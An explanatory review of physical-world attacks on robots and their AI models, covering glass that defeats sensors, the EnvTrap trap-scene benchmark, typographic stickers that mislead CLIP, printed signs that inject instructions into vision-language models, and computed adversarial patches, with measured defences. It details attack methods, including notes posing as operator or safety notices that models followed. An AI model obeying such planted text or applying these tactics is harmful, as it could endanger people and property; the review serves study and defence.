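Two delivery robots drove through the glass of bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026, with no attacker involved. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) dates the first crash, by a Serve Robotics robot, to March 22 and the second, by a Coco Robotics robot, to March 24. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) also gives March 22 for the first, but Popular Science reported March 23. Serve said nobody was injured in its crash, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026).

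Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, told reporters that three sensors had failed at once. The company relies on several sensors so that the others catch what one misses, which works if they fail for different reasons. If they all depend on light, one clean pane can defeat them all, and a fourth sensor of the same kind would help very little. Counting the physical principles a robot's sensors rely on is therefore more useful than counting the sensors.

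Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, attributed the Coco crash both to dull light, which made the glass hard to detect, and to a remote operator, who chose to steer around a post by going through the shelter. Calling a person is the standard last resort for a robot that can't find a way through, but this operator saw the scene through the robot's own sensors. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through bus shelters, however clear the way looks, and Serve's robots now slow down near them. Both measures depend on knowing where the shelters are, so they would do little against a sheet of glass that someone had put somewhere new.

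Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects the season played a part. Dirt and snow collect on the shelters in winter and make the glass easier to detect, and then rain washes it clean. An attacker could wash the glass with a cloth and a bucket of water, and few people would suspect sabotage.

Before the crashes, Hopkins, Murali and colleagues worked on the problem in Kumar's laboratory with a 280-gram drone (*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, 2025). When the drone's depth camera faces a pane of glass, nearly all the light bounces away, and the pane looks like empty space. Light comes straight back only where it hits the glass at a right angle, which produces a small bright speck. They added an ultrasonic sensor because glass reflects sound. Their software uses the echo to ignore objects behind the glass,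 finds the speck, and fills the empty area around it with a solid surface that the drone can avoid.

The researchers tested the system by carrying the drone towards a pane of glass by hand. Recall is the share of the glass that the system found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

| Approach | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, nothing behind the glass | 96% | 92.3% |
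| At a 5-degree angle, nothing behind the glass | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Straight on, objects behind the glass | 79.6% | 92.1% |
| At an angle, objects behind the glass | 41.3% | 100% |

The last row is the most realistic case, since a robot rarely meets a window exactly head-on with an empty room behind it. The system missed more than half of the glass in that case. Switching off the ultrasonic sensor's filter did not change recall there, although it lowered recall from 79.6% to 65.7% in the straight approach. Hopkins and colleagues also tried a different detector for comparison. It found 97.2% of a clear pane at an angle, but only 68.2% of its detections were correct, so a robot using it would often brake for glass that isn't there.

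An attacker could close a glass door that is normally open, or leave a mirror leaning against a wall on the pretext of redecorating. Either is much easier than carrying a pane of glass through a factory, which is heavy, fragile and likely to attract attention. Glass could do more harm than a trolley because the scanners that trigger the protective stop on a robot like the MiR250 are also lasers, so the robot doesn't brake if they miss the glass. Coco's robots travel at about 5 miles per hour at most, but one still shattered a bus shelter.

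### The vase on the book

Better sensors would not help a robot that sees an object clearly but handles it without considering what will happen next. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, November 2026) tested how often this goes wrong. The attacker may look at the room and move objects already in it by no more than half a metre, but may not bring anything in, change the instruction, tamper with the cameras or see inside the robot's model. The object the robot has to handle stays in view.

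Suppose the instruction is "clear the desk", and there is a book on the desk that the robot should put away. The researchers would build three versions of the scene:

- Safe scene: a heavy vase stands well away from the book. The robot removes the book, and nothing else happens.
- Trap scene: the vase stands on the book. The same movement takes away its support, and the vase falls.
- Null-trap scene: the vase stands next to the book. The desk looks about as different from the safe scene as it does in the trap scene, but the vase stays where it is.

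The null-trap scene is a matched control, changed as visibly as the trap scene but without the element that should cause the failure. If a robot fails in both scenes, the unfamiliar layout may be the cause, but if it fails only in the trap scene, the likely cause is the vase's position on top of the book.

Liu and colleagues also define success formally. Let π be the robot's policy, I the instruction and E the arrangement of objects. Y(π, I, E) is what happens, and h(Y) is 1 if the outcome is hazardous and 0 if it isn't. The attack succeeds when

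h(Y(π, I, E_safe)) = 0 and h(Y(π, I, E_trap)) = 1.

The policy and the instruction are the same in both scenes, so if the robot would have dropped the vase anyway, the drop does not count as a success for the attacker.

In the benchmark, the object weighs 0.5 to 2 kilograms and falls from a support 30 to 80 centimetres high. The heaviest object, falling from the highest support, lands with about 16 joules of energy (2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m), the same as a two-litre bottle of water knocked off a table. That can break a vase or hurt an adult's foot, and it could injure a toddler beside the desk much more seriously.

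The researchers kept a set of three scenes only if it passed three checks. The trap had to stay stable for 30 simulated seconds without the robot. The robot's usual action had to cause the hazard in the trap scene but not in the other two. All five volunteers had to agree that the layouts were plausible. This produced 143 templates with seven kinds of hazard. Besides supports, the hazards include a microwave door that swings into a nearby object, an obstacle in the way of the robot's arm, a grasp that is too shallow, a movement that is too fast, and plastic that the robot puts into a hot pan or a running microwave.

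The main experiment used five action policies in simulation. Four are VLAs, and the fifth, ACT, is a simpler model that imitates demonstrations.

| Policy | Safe task completed | Hazard in trap scenes | Hazard in null-trap scenes | Hazard in trap scenes with guard | Safe task completed with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 86.4% |
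| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 80.0% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 7.9% | 82.1% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 84.3% |

The policies caused a hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes and in at most 1.4% of null-trap scenes. In more than nine out of ten pairs, a policy's first eight actions were identical in the safe scene and the trap scene. The trap rates come from 140 attempts per policy, so a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is far too small to explain a gap of more than 78 points.

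The formal definition gives lower figures because it counts only pairs in which the robot first completed the safe task without a hazard. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 62.9% of pairs for OpenVLA and 87.1% for π0, with the other three models in between. These figures are fairer to compare with those for other attacks.

The researchers selected scenes in which the usual action causes the hazard, so the trap rates don't measure how many real desks are dangerous. In these scenes, a policy that ignores the vase completely will trigger the trap about as often as it manages the chore. The second and third columns of the table are close, which is strong evidence that these policies take almost no account of what rests on what.

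Liu and colleagues also tested two world models. These models predict how a scene will develop after an action, yet they caused hazards in 81.4% and 86.4% of trap scenes. In a separate check, models were much better at answering questions such as "Is object A supporting object B?" than at predicting the result of an action. The models apparently had some of the necessary information but did not use it to judge the action.

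People recognise these hazards easily. Ten volunteers each looked at 30 scenes, half of them traps, and judged whether the proposed action was safe. They identified 96.0% of the traps and 95.3% of the safe scenes, for a balanced accuracy of 95.7%. The comparison with robots favours people somewhat, because the researchers asked only the people to look for danger. Someone clearing a desk in a hurry can also knock things over. The 30 scenes included no null-trap scenes, so a volunteer could have scored well just by calling every odd-looking layout dangerous.

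The researchers then repeated the test on real robots. They first tested OpenVLA and π0 on three kinds of task, with 60 trials per model in each type of scene. They later added RDT and covered all seven kinds of task, with 140 trials per model. In the larger test, the robots caused hazards in 82.4% of trap scenes and 1.2% of null-trap scenes, almost the same as in simulation, and completed only 59.0% of the safe tasks. Being bad at a task evidently doesn't make a robot safer in a trap scene, because it can still pull the book out from under the vase before failing to put the book away.

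### A second model that checks each action

As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained a guard, a separate model that takes the camera image and the proposed action and predicts whether the result will be hazardous. If so, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again. Each check takes about 0.17 seconds. In simulation, the guard cut the hazard rate by an average of 76.3 percentage points across the five policies. Prompting a model to reason step by step about the consequences, with the same amount of computation, cut it by 47.0 points.

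With the guard on, the robots' success rate on ordinary tasks in safe scenes fell by about five percentage points on average, and by 9.3 points for π0, the most capable of the five models. For a household that asks for a dozen chores a day, a five-point drop means roughly four more failures a week. Many owners would accept this to avoid broken crockery, but some would probably switch the guard off.

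On the real robots, the guard reduced the hazard rate in trap scenes from 82.4% to 19.5%, while success in safe scenes hardly changed overall. It did worst with obstacles in the arm's path, where the robots still caused a hazard in 35% to 50% of trials. This is probably because the guard uses a single image and a short description of the action, and neither shows exactly where the elbow will go.

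A guard may also recognize only the hazards it was trained on. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-5 to invent hazards without showing it their own. They kept two: an object resting in the gap of a drawer, which falls when the drawer opens, and an object in the path of a swinging door. In these scenes, the guard lowered the hazard rate from 84.2% to 24.2%, but it also lowered success in safe scenes by 7.5 points. This is encouraging, although the door resembles the microwave door in the training data, and two tasks cover only a small part of what can go wrong in a kitchen.

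Liu and colleagues measured how often the guarded robot avoided the hazard in a trap scene, but not how often it then cleared the desk safely, for example by lifting the vase off first. The second figure matters because a robot that froze in front of every stacked object would score perfectly on the first. Freezing is better for the owner than causing harm, but an attacker who wanted the robot to look useless would still succeed.

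### How far the EnvTrap results apply

Not all seven kinds of hazard fit the attacker that the study describes. It is hard to see how moving objects around could make a robot grip a bottle too loosely or carry a cup too fast. The hot pan fits even less well, because its temperature is the same in all three scenes and putting plastic into it is unsafe wherever the other objects are. The supports, the swinging doors and the obstacles in the arm's way do fit. In the real-robot trials, these three kinds alone led to hazards in 152 of 180 trap scenes (84%), and in 45 of 180 (25%) with the guard, so the main finding does not depend on the doubtful kinds.

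The researchers also wrote the templates' actions and hazards by hand, and software then generated the scenes. The templates therefore cover only the dangers they thought of. Each real-robot test used only one task per category.

All five policies are research models from 2023 and 2024, and none controls a current commercial robot. Newer systems such as Helix 2.5 or Gemini Robotics 2.5 might do better. The reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2.5 could notice the vase before the robot moves, but nobody can tell from EnvTrap whether it would.

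It is unclear which model Liu and colleagues tested as RT-2. They say they used released checkpoints, meaning published copies of the trained models, for the VLAs. But Google, which presented RT-2 in 2023, did not publish the trained model, and the researchers do not explain how they obtained it. They also report training it further for the GPT-5 test, which requires access to the model itself. They may have used a reconstruction by other researchers. Until they clarify this, it is safer to disregard the RT-2 results. The range of 78.6% to 92.9% stays the same without them, because its two ends come from RDT and π0.

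An attacker in a real home would have to guess what the robot will be told to do. The benchmark leaves out this difficulty because the researchers started from an instruction and designed the trap to fit it. A resident who knows that the robot clears the table every evening can easily predict the instruction, and a guest could give it themselves. A cleaner who leaves at noon runs the risk that someone will move the vase before the robot gets to the book.

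The same scenes arise without an attacker. People put mugs on magazines, leave drawers half open and stand bottles next to the microwave, and the volunteers accepted every layout in the benchmark as plausible. Liu and colleagues did not count how often such arrangements occur in homes. If one chore in 200 involved one, a robot that did a dozen chores a day would encounter one about every 17 days. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to test for them even if it considers sabotage by family members far-fetched.

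## Can a printed word make a robot take the wrong object or the wrong route?

Printed words can make a robot misidentify an object. In simulated homes, a sticker with the name of the wanted object led a robot to pick up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 attempts. Words can also act as instructions. When researchers put up a sign telling a small robot car to go ahead, the model controlling it produced a command to drive towards an obstacle in about nine out of ten photographs. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Larger models are mostly better at ignoring a false label, but some still follow a false instruction.

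### Why a label can outweigh the object

A robot that fetches anything its owner can name needs a vision model without a fixed list of objects. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, according to *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026). CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a phrase into another vector of the same length. Training moved the vectors of each image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

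To name an object, CLIP compares the image's vector v with the vector tₖ of each candidate phrase, such as "a photo of a cup". The phrase with the highest cosine similarity wins:

cos(v, tₖ) = (v · tₖ) / (|v| × |tₖ|)

The result depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Photos on the web often contain words from their own captions. A photo of a shop front, for example, shows the shop's name, so a model that reads the sign can match the photo to its caption more easily. The model therefore learns during training to read text in images, and the written word "cup" moves an image's vector towards the vector for "a photo of a cup", much as a real cup would.

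In an invented example with two numbers per vector, suppose "cup" has the vector (1, 0) and "bottle" has (0, 1). A photo of a bottle has the vector (5, 12), whose length is 13. Its similarity is 5/13 = 0.38 to "cup" and 12/13 = 0.92 to "bottle", so the model correctly answers "bottle". Sticking the word "cup" on the bottle adds 11 to the first number. The new vector, (16, 12), has a length of 20, and its similarities are 16/20 = 0.80 to "cup" and 12/20 = 0.60 to "bottle". The model now answers "cup", even though the photo contains as much evidence of a bottle as before (the second number is still 12).

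*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect inside CLIP. As the model processes an image in layers, information about the object builds up gradually, but information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of the layers. A few attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the image, pass the information about words to the final vector. False labels had less influence when the researchers turned these heads' attention away from the image, and more when they turned it towards the image. This is good evidence that the heads cause the error and don't merely react to text.

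### A sticky note beside the object

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photos of everyday objects to measure how common the weakness is. Each object had a sticky note beside it with an unrelated handwritten word. As a matched control, they covered the writing with the note's colour.

Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the word about twice as often as the object. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 81.4% for a model from the SigLIP family, which works much like CLIP. OpenVLA, one of the robot models in the vase experiment, also uses a SigLIP model to process images, but we can't tell from a wrong answer in this test how a robot's arm would move.

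Models that combine vision with a large language model often did better. Two versions of the open model LLaVA use the same CLIP component, but the one with 13 billion parameters lost 41 points and the one with 34 billion lost 14. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 points and GPT-4o lost 3. Larger models don't always lose less, since a version of Llama with 90 billion parameters lost 28.

The quiz makes the attack easier than it would be at home, because the false word is always one of two possible answers. A "taxi" label shouldn't make a robot pick up an object when it is looking for a cup, so an attacker in a home has to guess what the owner will ask for. Tests that add the words by computer may also overstate the danger. In *SCAM*, computer-added words lowered the 99 models' scores by 36 points on average, compared with 26 for handwritten words.

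### The sticker in the simulated home

Iranmanesh and Liu tested how such an error affects a robot that handles objects. They used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and put it down somewhere else. They assumed the attacker is a visitor or an insider who has a printer and knows roughly what kinds of things the robot fetches, but knows nothing about its software.

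The original HomeRobot system does not react to text in this way, so the researchers added CLIP to it. The original detector still outlines each object and measures its position. CLIP then compares the picture inside each outline with the name of the wanted object, and the robot targets the best match if its score reaches the researchers' threshold of 0.28. Without stickers, the wanted object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the object's name can score as high as the object itself, so a threshold strict enough to reject the sticker would also reject the object.

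Even without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks. In another 49 it failed only to put the object down, and in 860 it never found the object. The researchers kept only the 59 tasks in which the robot at least reached the destination, because in the others it failed earlier even without a sticker. They then added one sticker to each scene. The robot picked up the wrong object in 7 of the 10 tasks it had completed (70%) and 33 of the 49 it had nearly completed (67.3%), or 67.8% overall. The first group is so small that one different outcome would have changed its rate by ten percentage points.

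In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough, without modelling contact, but a real gripper may not be able to lift a piece of paper off a table. In a real home, many of these attacks would probably end with the robot failing to grasp anything. In the other three, the robot picked up a knife in front of the sticker, because the picture that CLIP scored included the word behind the knife. These three are the most worrying, since a robot could hand a knife to someone who had asked for a cup.

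The attack failed in 19 tasks because the viewing angle, an object in the way or a poorly cropped picture kept the sticker below the threshold. Iranmanesh and Liu describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, but they chose positions where the robot would see the sticker clearly and before the real object. An attacker who guessed the robot's route wrongly would succeed less often.

The comparison may also have changed two things at once, the sticker and the CLIP module. The paper attributes the failures in the sticker-free runs to the "unmodified" robot, which suggests that those runs lacked the module. Testing a blank sticker with the module in place would have separated the two effects. Still, a robot is unlikely to mistake a plain piece of paper for a cup 37 times, so the word was almost certainly the main cause. Iranmanesh and Liu also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation system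 that uses CLIP. This supports their choice of module, although EmbCLIP does not pick up objects.

### One wrong entry in the map

The robot's semantic map divides the home into five-centimetre cubes. When an object's score passes the threshold, the software stores the target's name in the cubes it occupies. The planner then takes the location from the map, sends the robot there and orders the grasp without checking the object again.

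In several tasks, the robot saw the sticker early, kept exploring for several seconds and then came back for it. In all 40 successful attacks, it acted on the stored entry. The sticker was still in view at that moment, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if someone removes it before the robot returns. Given the design, the robot would presumably return to the same spot and try to grasp whatever was there.

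A tester therefore has to record when each map entry changed, because a video of the grasp may not show the cause. In a VLA without such a map, a printed word could affect the robot's movements for as long as the word is in view.

### Signs that work as instructions

A sign can also contain an order. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such signs could redirect drones and cars that make decisions using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. They assume a black-box attacker, who can't touch the vehicle or its software but can question the same model in advance and knows the operator's standing instructions. Most visitors to a home would not manage this much preparation. The researchers' software tried different wordings and colours on photos and kept the signs that the model followed most often.

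For the real-world test, the researchers placed one small robot car in front of another, so the model controlling the rear car should have ordered a stop. A printed sign told the model to go ahead. The researchers took photos in different lighting and counted how often the model ordered the car forward. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL.

| Wrong decision | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
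|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses an unsafe roof (simulated images) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone takes a civilian car for a police car (simulated images) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car follows the attacker's command (street photos) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car drives on, sign on the car in front | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car drives on, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

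The images in the first three rows were not used to design the signs, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see. InternVL often made the wrong decision even without a sign, and on the street photos the sign raised its rate of wrong decisions by only 18 points.

These rates count the model's answers to individual images, not collisions. The researchers also tested a simulated drone over its whole approach. It always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with one. They did not test a neutral sign on the robot car, although GPT-4o's explanations give the sign as the reason for driving on. One explanation mentions that the car might hit something, but GPT-4o still output the command to move forward.

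A factory vehicle that navigates only by laser scans and a map does not read signs. If a manufacturer added a vision-language model to choose the route, a sign could send the vehicle down the wrong aisle, but the laser scanners could still trigger a protective stop before a collision.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to household work and has a better control. A robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The researchers photographed the table with a printed note on it and asked three models to plan the next action, but the arm never moved. An attack counted as successful if the plan matched what the note's author would have wanted. The ranges below cover three wordings of the owner's command.

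| Content of the note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain label for a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| Supposed operator, system or safety notice | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

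The greeting had no effect, so the errors came from what the other notes meant. Plain labels had no effect either, but they named baskets and places, so we can't tell whether a false label on a bottle would work. Notes that claimed false authority were by far the most effective. More detailed commands from the owner did not help. When the owner spelled out the whole sorting rule, GPT-4o and Gemini followed the notes more often, partly because a note could then replace the rule.

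In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so a saved explanation may help an investigator find the cause of a strange action after someone has removed the note. Samarakoon and colleagues think Qwen did well mainly because it overlooked the notes. If so, a more conspicuous note might succeed more often. Their data only partly support this view, since Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks.

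The 5,670 trials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 567 different combinations of photo, command and model. The researchers repeated each combination ten times, at a setting that gives nearly the same answer every time. *When Prompts Control Robots*, a 2026 study of notices, appliance labels and wall signs, is further removed from real rooms because it passed the text directly to the language model, without a camera. It describes its success rates as an upper bound.

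None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026, such as Gemini Robotics 2.5. Even Samarakoon and colleagues, writing in August 2026, used models from 2024 and 2025. The *SCAM* results suggest that plain labels will rarely mislead a robot with a strong language model, but there is no comparable trend for printed instructions. Old models still matter because a manufacturer may keep a small vision model that runs quickly on the robot itself.

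Spoken words can have a similar effect. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) reports that a false safety alert spoken near a robot may cause its language model to halt it.

### Jam jars, posters and bar codes

People often mislabel things without meaning any harm, for example by keeping screws in jam jars, soup in ice-cream tubs or winter clothes in banana boxes. Text can also be part of the background, as on a poster behind a shelf. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists seven kinds of text that commonly appear alongside objects, including street signs, billboards and engraved metal plates. Background text matters because the word that misled CLIP in the example of the three knives was not on the knife. As with the vase on the book, the same test scenes can cover both accidents and attacks.

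Factories rely more on codes. A scanner turns a bar code into a number, and a database supplies the product name, so the robot doesn't need a vision model to recognize the object. Many codes include a check digit that catches misreadings, but it can't catch a valid code on the wrong box. If someone swaps the labels on two boxes, the robot delivers the wrong parts even though every scan is correct. The same happens when an employee reuses a carton and forgets to remove the old label.

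The best check here is to measure a property that the label can't change, such as weight. If the database lists the product at two kilograms and the robot lifts five, the robot can stop and ask. Checking weight doesn't help when the two products weigh the same, as left-hand and right-hand versions of a part often do.

### What the defences achieve

A robot can treat writing in the scene as information about the room, without accepting it as an order. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against their notes and measured how often the attacks still succeeded:

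| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore writing in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second query to check the plan against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Painting over all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but that task requires no reading. Painting over all text would be a poor choice for a robot that has to tell salt from sugar or find the right medicine. The second query keeps the text readable and blocks most of the attacks, but adds a delay before each action.

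Engineers can also change the vision model. Hufe and colleagues switched off the attention heads that pass on written words, which raised a CLIP model's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on one set of photos with false labels. Defense-Prefix, an older method that adds a learned marker to the object names, reached 62.2% on that set but did better on another, with 82.8% against 60.6%. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly changed by less than one point. The model with heads switched off still got 29% of the first set wrong, and the method may help less in larger systems, which also use image information that doesn't pass through these heads.

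In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) propose a defence that replaces suspicious words. They first tested whether the look or the meaning of the text causes the errors. With false text in the image, two models answered 57.1% of questions correctly. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font or contrast, raised this only to 64.6%. Changing or removing the words raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for images without false text. A faded or crooked label can therefore still mislead a robot.

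*QuISE* makes two copies of the image, each with different irrelevant words in place of the suspicious ones. It changes the model's original answer only if both copies lead to the same new answer. The method corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that false text had caused, and introduced errors into 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the text. When a question depends on the label, the two copies usually produce different answers, so QuISE keeps the original one. The robot can therefore still read the label on a medicine bottle, but QuISE doesn't correct the robot's answer if that label is false.

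For robots with a semantic map, Iranmanesh and Liu propose three further checks but did not measure their effect. The software could store a label only after the robot has viewed the object from several sides, flag any picture that contains text, or run the recognition again just before the grasp. Repeating the recognition would probably have helped little in their own experiment, because the sticker was still in view at the time of the grasp and CLIP would most likely have given the same wrong answer.

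Checking the object's shape is more promising because it does not depend on the same evidence. A depth camera can distinguish a flat sticker from a cup, which might have prevented many of the 37 sticker grasps. It might also have detected the knives.

Burbano and colleagues doubt that filtering text or authenticating instructions can solve the problem in public places. A driverless car, for example, has to respond to a stranger holding a stop sign at roadworks. They argue that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. Their team still plans to explore authentication, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. The problem is much easier to solve in a factory, where the operator can decide that a robot's task may be changed only through the control system, never by a written notice. In a home, the robot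 could accept orders only from members of the household.

Such rules keep a robot from following false orders, but a false label can still make it take the wrong object. If someone labels a bottle of clear cleaning fluid "water" and a user asks for water, the robot may bring the cleaning fluid, because the order is genuine and the bottle has the right shape and a plausible weight. A person who couldn't smell the contents might make the same mistake.

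## Do computed patches and altered objects work outside the laboratory?

A printed pattern can stop a robot arm from doing its job, at least in a laboratory. In the best documented test, placing a computed patch in view cut an arm's success rate at putting a bottle into a pot from 72% to 12%. The researchers had access to the internals of the model that controlled the arm, which few people in a home or factory have. Patches computed on one model are less reliable against another, and all the robot experiments below attacked research models, not the software of a robot on sale.

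### How a program finds the pattern

To compute an adversarial patch, a program pastes a square of random colours into pictures from the robot's camera and measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. It then adjusts the colours to increase the error, and repeats the process many times.

A pattern tuned to a single picture usually stops working as soon as the camera moves. Researchers therefore look for a pattern that causes a large average error over many simulated views. This method, which Athalye and colleagues published in 2018, is known as expectation over transformation. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, state the goal for robots in roughly this form:

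δ* = arg max E[ J( P(x, δ, T); π ) ], with S(δ) < ρ

- δ is the patch, stored as colour values, and δ* is the patch that gives the highest average error.
- x is a camera image from one of the robot's tasks.
- T is a random simulated change, such as a rotation or a different position.
- P pastes the changed patch into the image.
- π is the robot's model.
- J measures the model's error, for example the distance between the movement it chooses and the correct one.
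- E is the average over all the images and changes.
- S(δ) is the area of the patch, and ρ is the largest area allowed.

Suppose one pattern misleads the model in 95% of head-on views and 10% of slanted ones, and another in 70% and 60%. If both kinds of view are equally common, the averages are 52.5% and 65%, so the program selects the second pattern even though it is worse head-on. The average covers only the changes that someone chose to simulate.

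### From a pasted picture to a printed board

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues attacked OpenVLA, one of the models from the vase experiment, with white-box access. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Without a patch, the robot failed 23.5% of the time. A random pattern raised this to 28.3%, and the most effective computed patch raised it to 100%. The patch covered about 5% of the image and hid neither the objects nor the arm.

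With a simpler patch, the robot failed 99.5% of its tasks, even though the average error in the arm's movements was only 11.4% of the largest possible one. Small errors add up because each wrong movement changes the next camera image.

The researchers then tried a printed patch on a real arm with a fixed camera, using tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The arm failed 43% of the time, counting only tasks it had managed without the patch. The 100% failure rate in simulation includes ordinary failures, so the two figures are not comparable. The 43% may also include a few ordinary failures, because a robot that succeeds once can fail at the next attempt. The paper gives the total as 100 trials, but mentions three tasks in one place and four in another.

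This paper and Lu and colleagues' paper also have tables of "physical" results that are easy to misread, because the researchers computed the patches from footage of real robots but tested them in the simulator.

Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (2026), in the later study *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 camera frames of a task and can't change the patch after that. The attacker still needs information from inside the model, including to decide where to place the patch.

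In simulation, OpenVLA failed 58.7% of its tasks when the attacker had seen 10 frames and 81.0% when the attacker had seen 30. It is unclear how many of these failures the attack caused, because the paper gives no failure rate for the simulator without an attack. The paper also lists a failure rate of only 12% on the longest tasks with one older patch, which is lower than the 46% that OpenVLA failed with no patch in Taowen Wang's tests.

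The real-robot results are clearer. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues printed a patch 18 centimetres wide, mounted it on a stiff board facing an overhead camera, and ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% for the bottle and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls. These are relative drops of 83% and 86%, the fairest figures to compare with Taowen Wang's 43%. The larger effect may be due to the board facing the camera, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

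Neither team reports a real-robot test with a matched control, such as a harmless print of the same size. A random pattern raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5 percentage points in Taowen Wang's simulations, but by 21 points in a later study by Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Xiaofei Wang's drops of 60 and 50 points are probably too large for this effect to explain fully, but it could account for a substantial part of them.

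### Models the attacker has never seen

Most attackers would have to compute the patch on a model they can download and hope it also works on the robot they are attacking. Lu and colleagues tested this by computing patches on OpenVLA and using them against two variants of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, and against π0, which has a different design. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed theirs on FastWAM, a world action model, which both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will develop. They then attacked four other models without using any information from inside them.

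The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks in simulation. Each figure is based on 400 attempts.

| Model under attack | Patch computed on | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all tasks | OpenVLA | 98.3% | Not reported | 5.8% or 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per task group | OpenVLA | 97.0% | Not reported | 43.5% or 61.5% |
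| π0 | OpenVLA | 92.0% | Not reported | 86.0% or 83.5% |
| LaWAM | FastWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8–41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | FastWAM | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8–41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | FastWAM | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3–50.0% |
| π0 | FastWAM | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3–26.0% |

In the first three rows, the first figure is for a patch computed from simulated images and the second is for one computed from footage of real robots. The ranges in the other rows cover two versions of the patch.

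Lu and colleagues' patch worked well against close relatives of OpenVLA but barely affected π0, lowering its success by 6 to 8.5 points. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a random pattern alone lowered π0's success by about 5 points. The FastWAM patch was much more effective against π0, even though FastWAM and π0 also differ in design. It lowered success far more than a random pattern in the same place, so the colours clearly mattered.

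All these models were "unseen" only in a limited sense. The researchers computed the FastWAM patch on one group of LIBERO tasks and tested it on that group and three others in the same simulator. Taowen Wang's team tried a harder transfer, from OpenVLA to LLaRA in another simulated environment. The most effective patch at each level of difficulty raised the failure rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. The largest rise came from a patch computed from footage of real robots. Patches computed in LIBERO added at most about 9 points.

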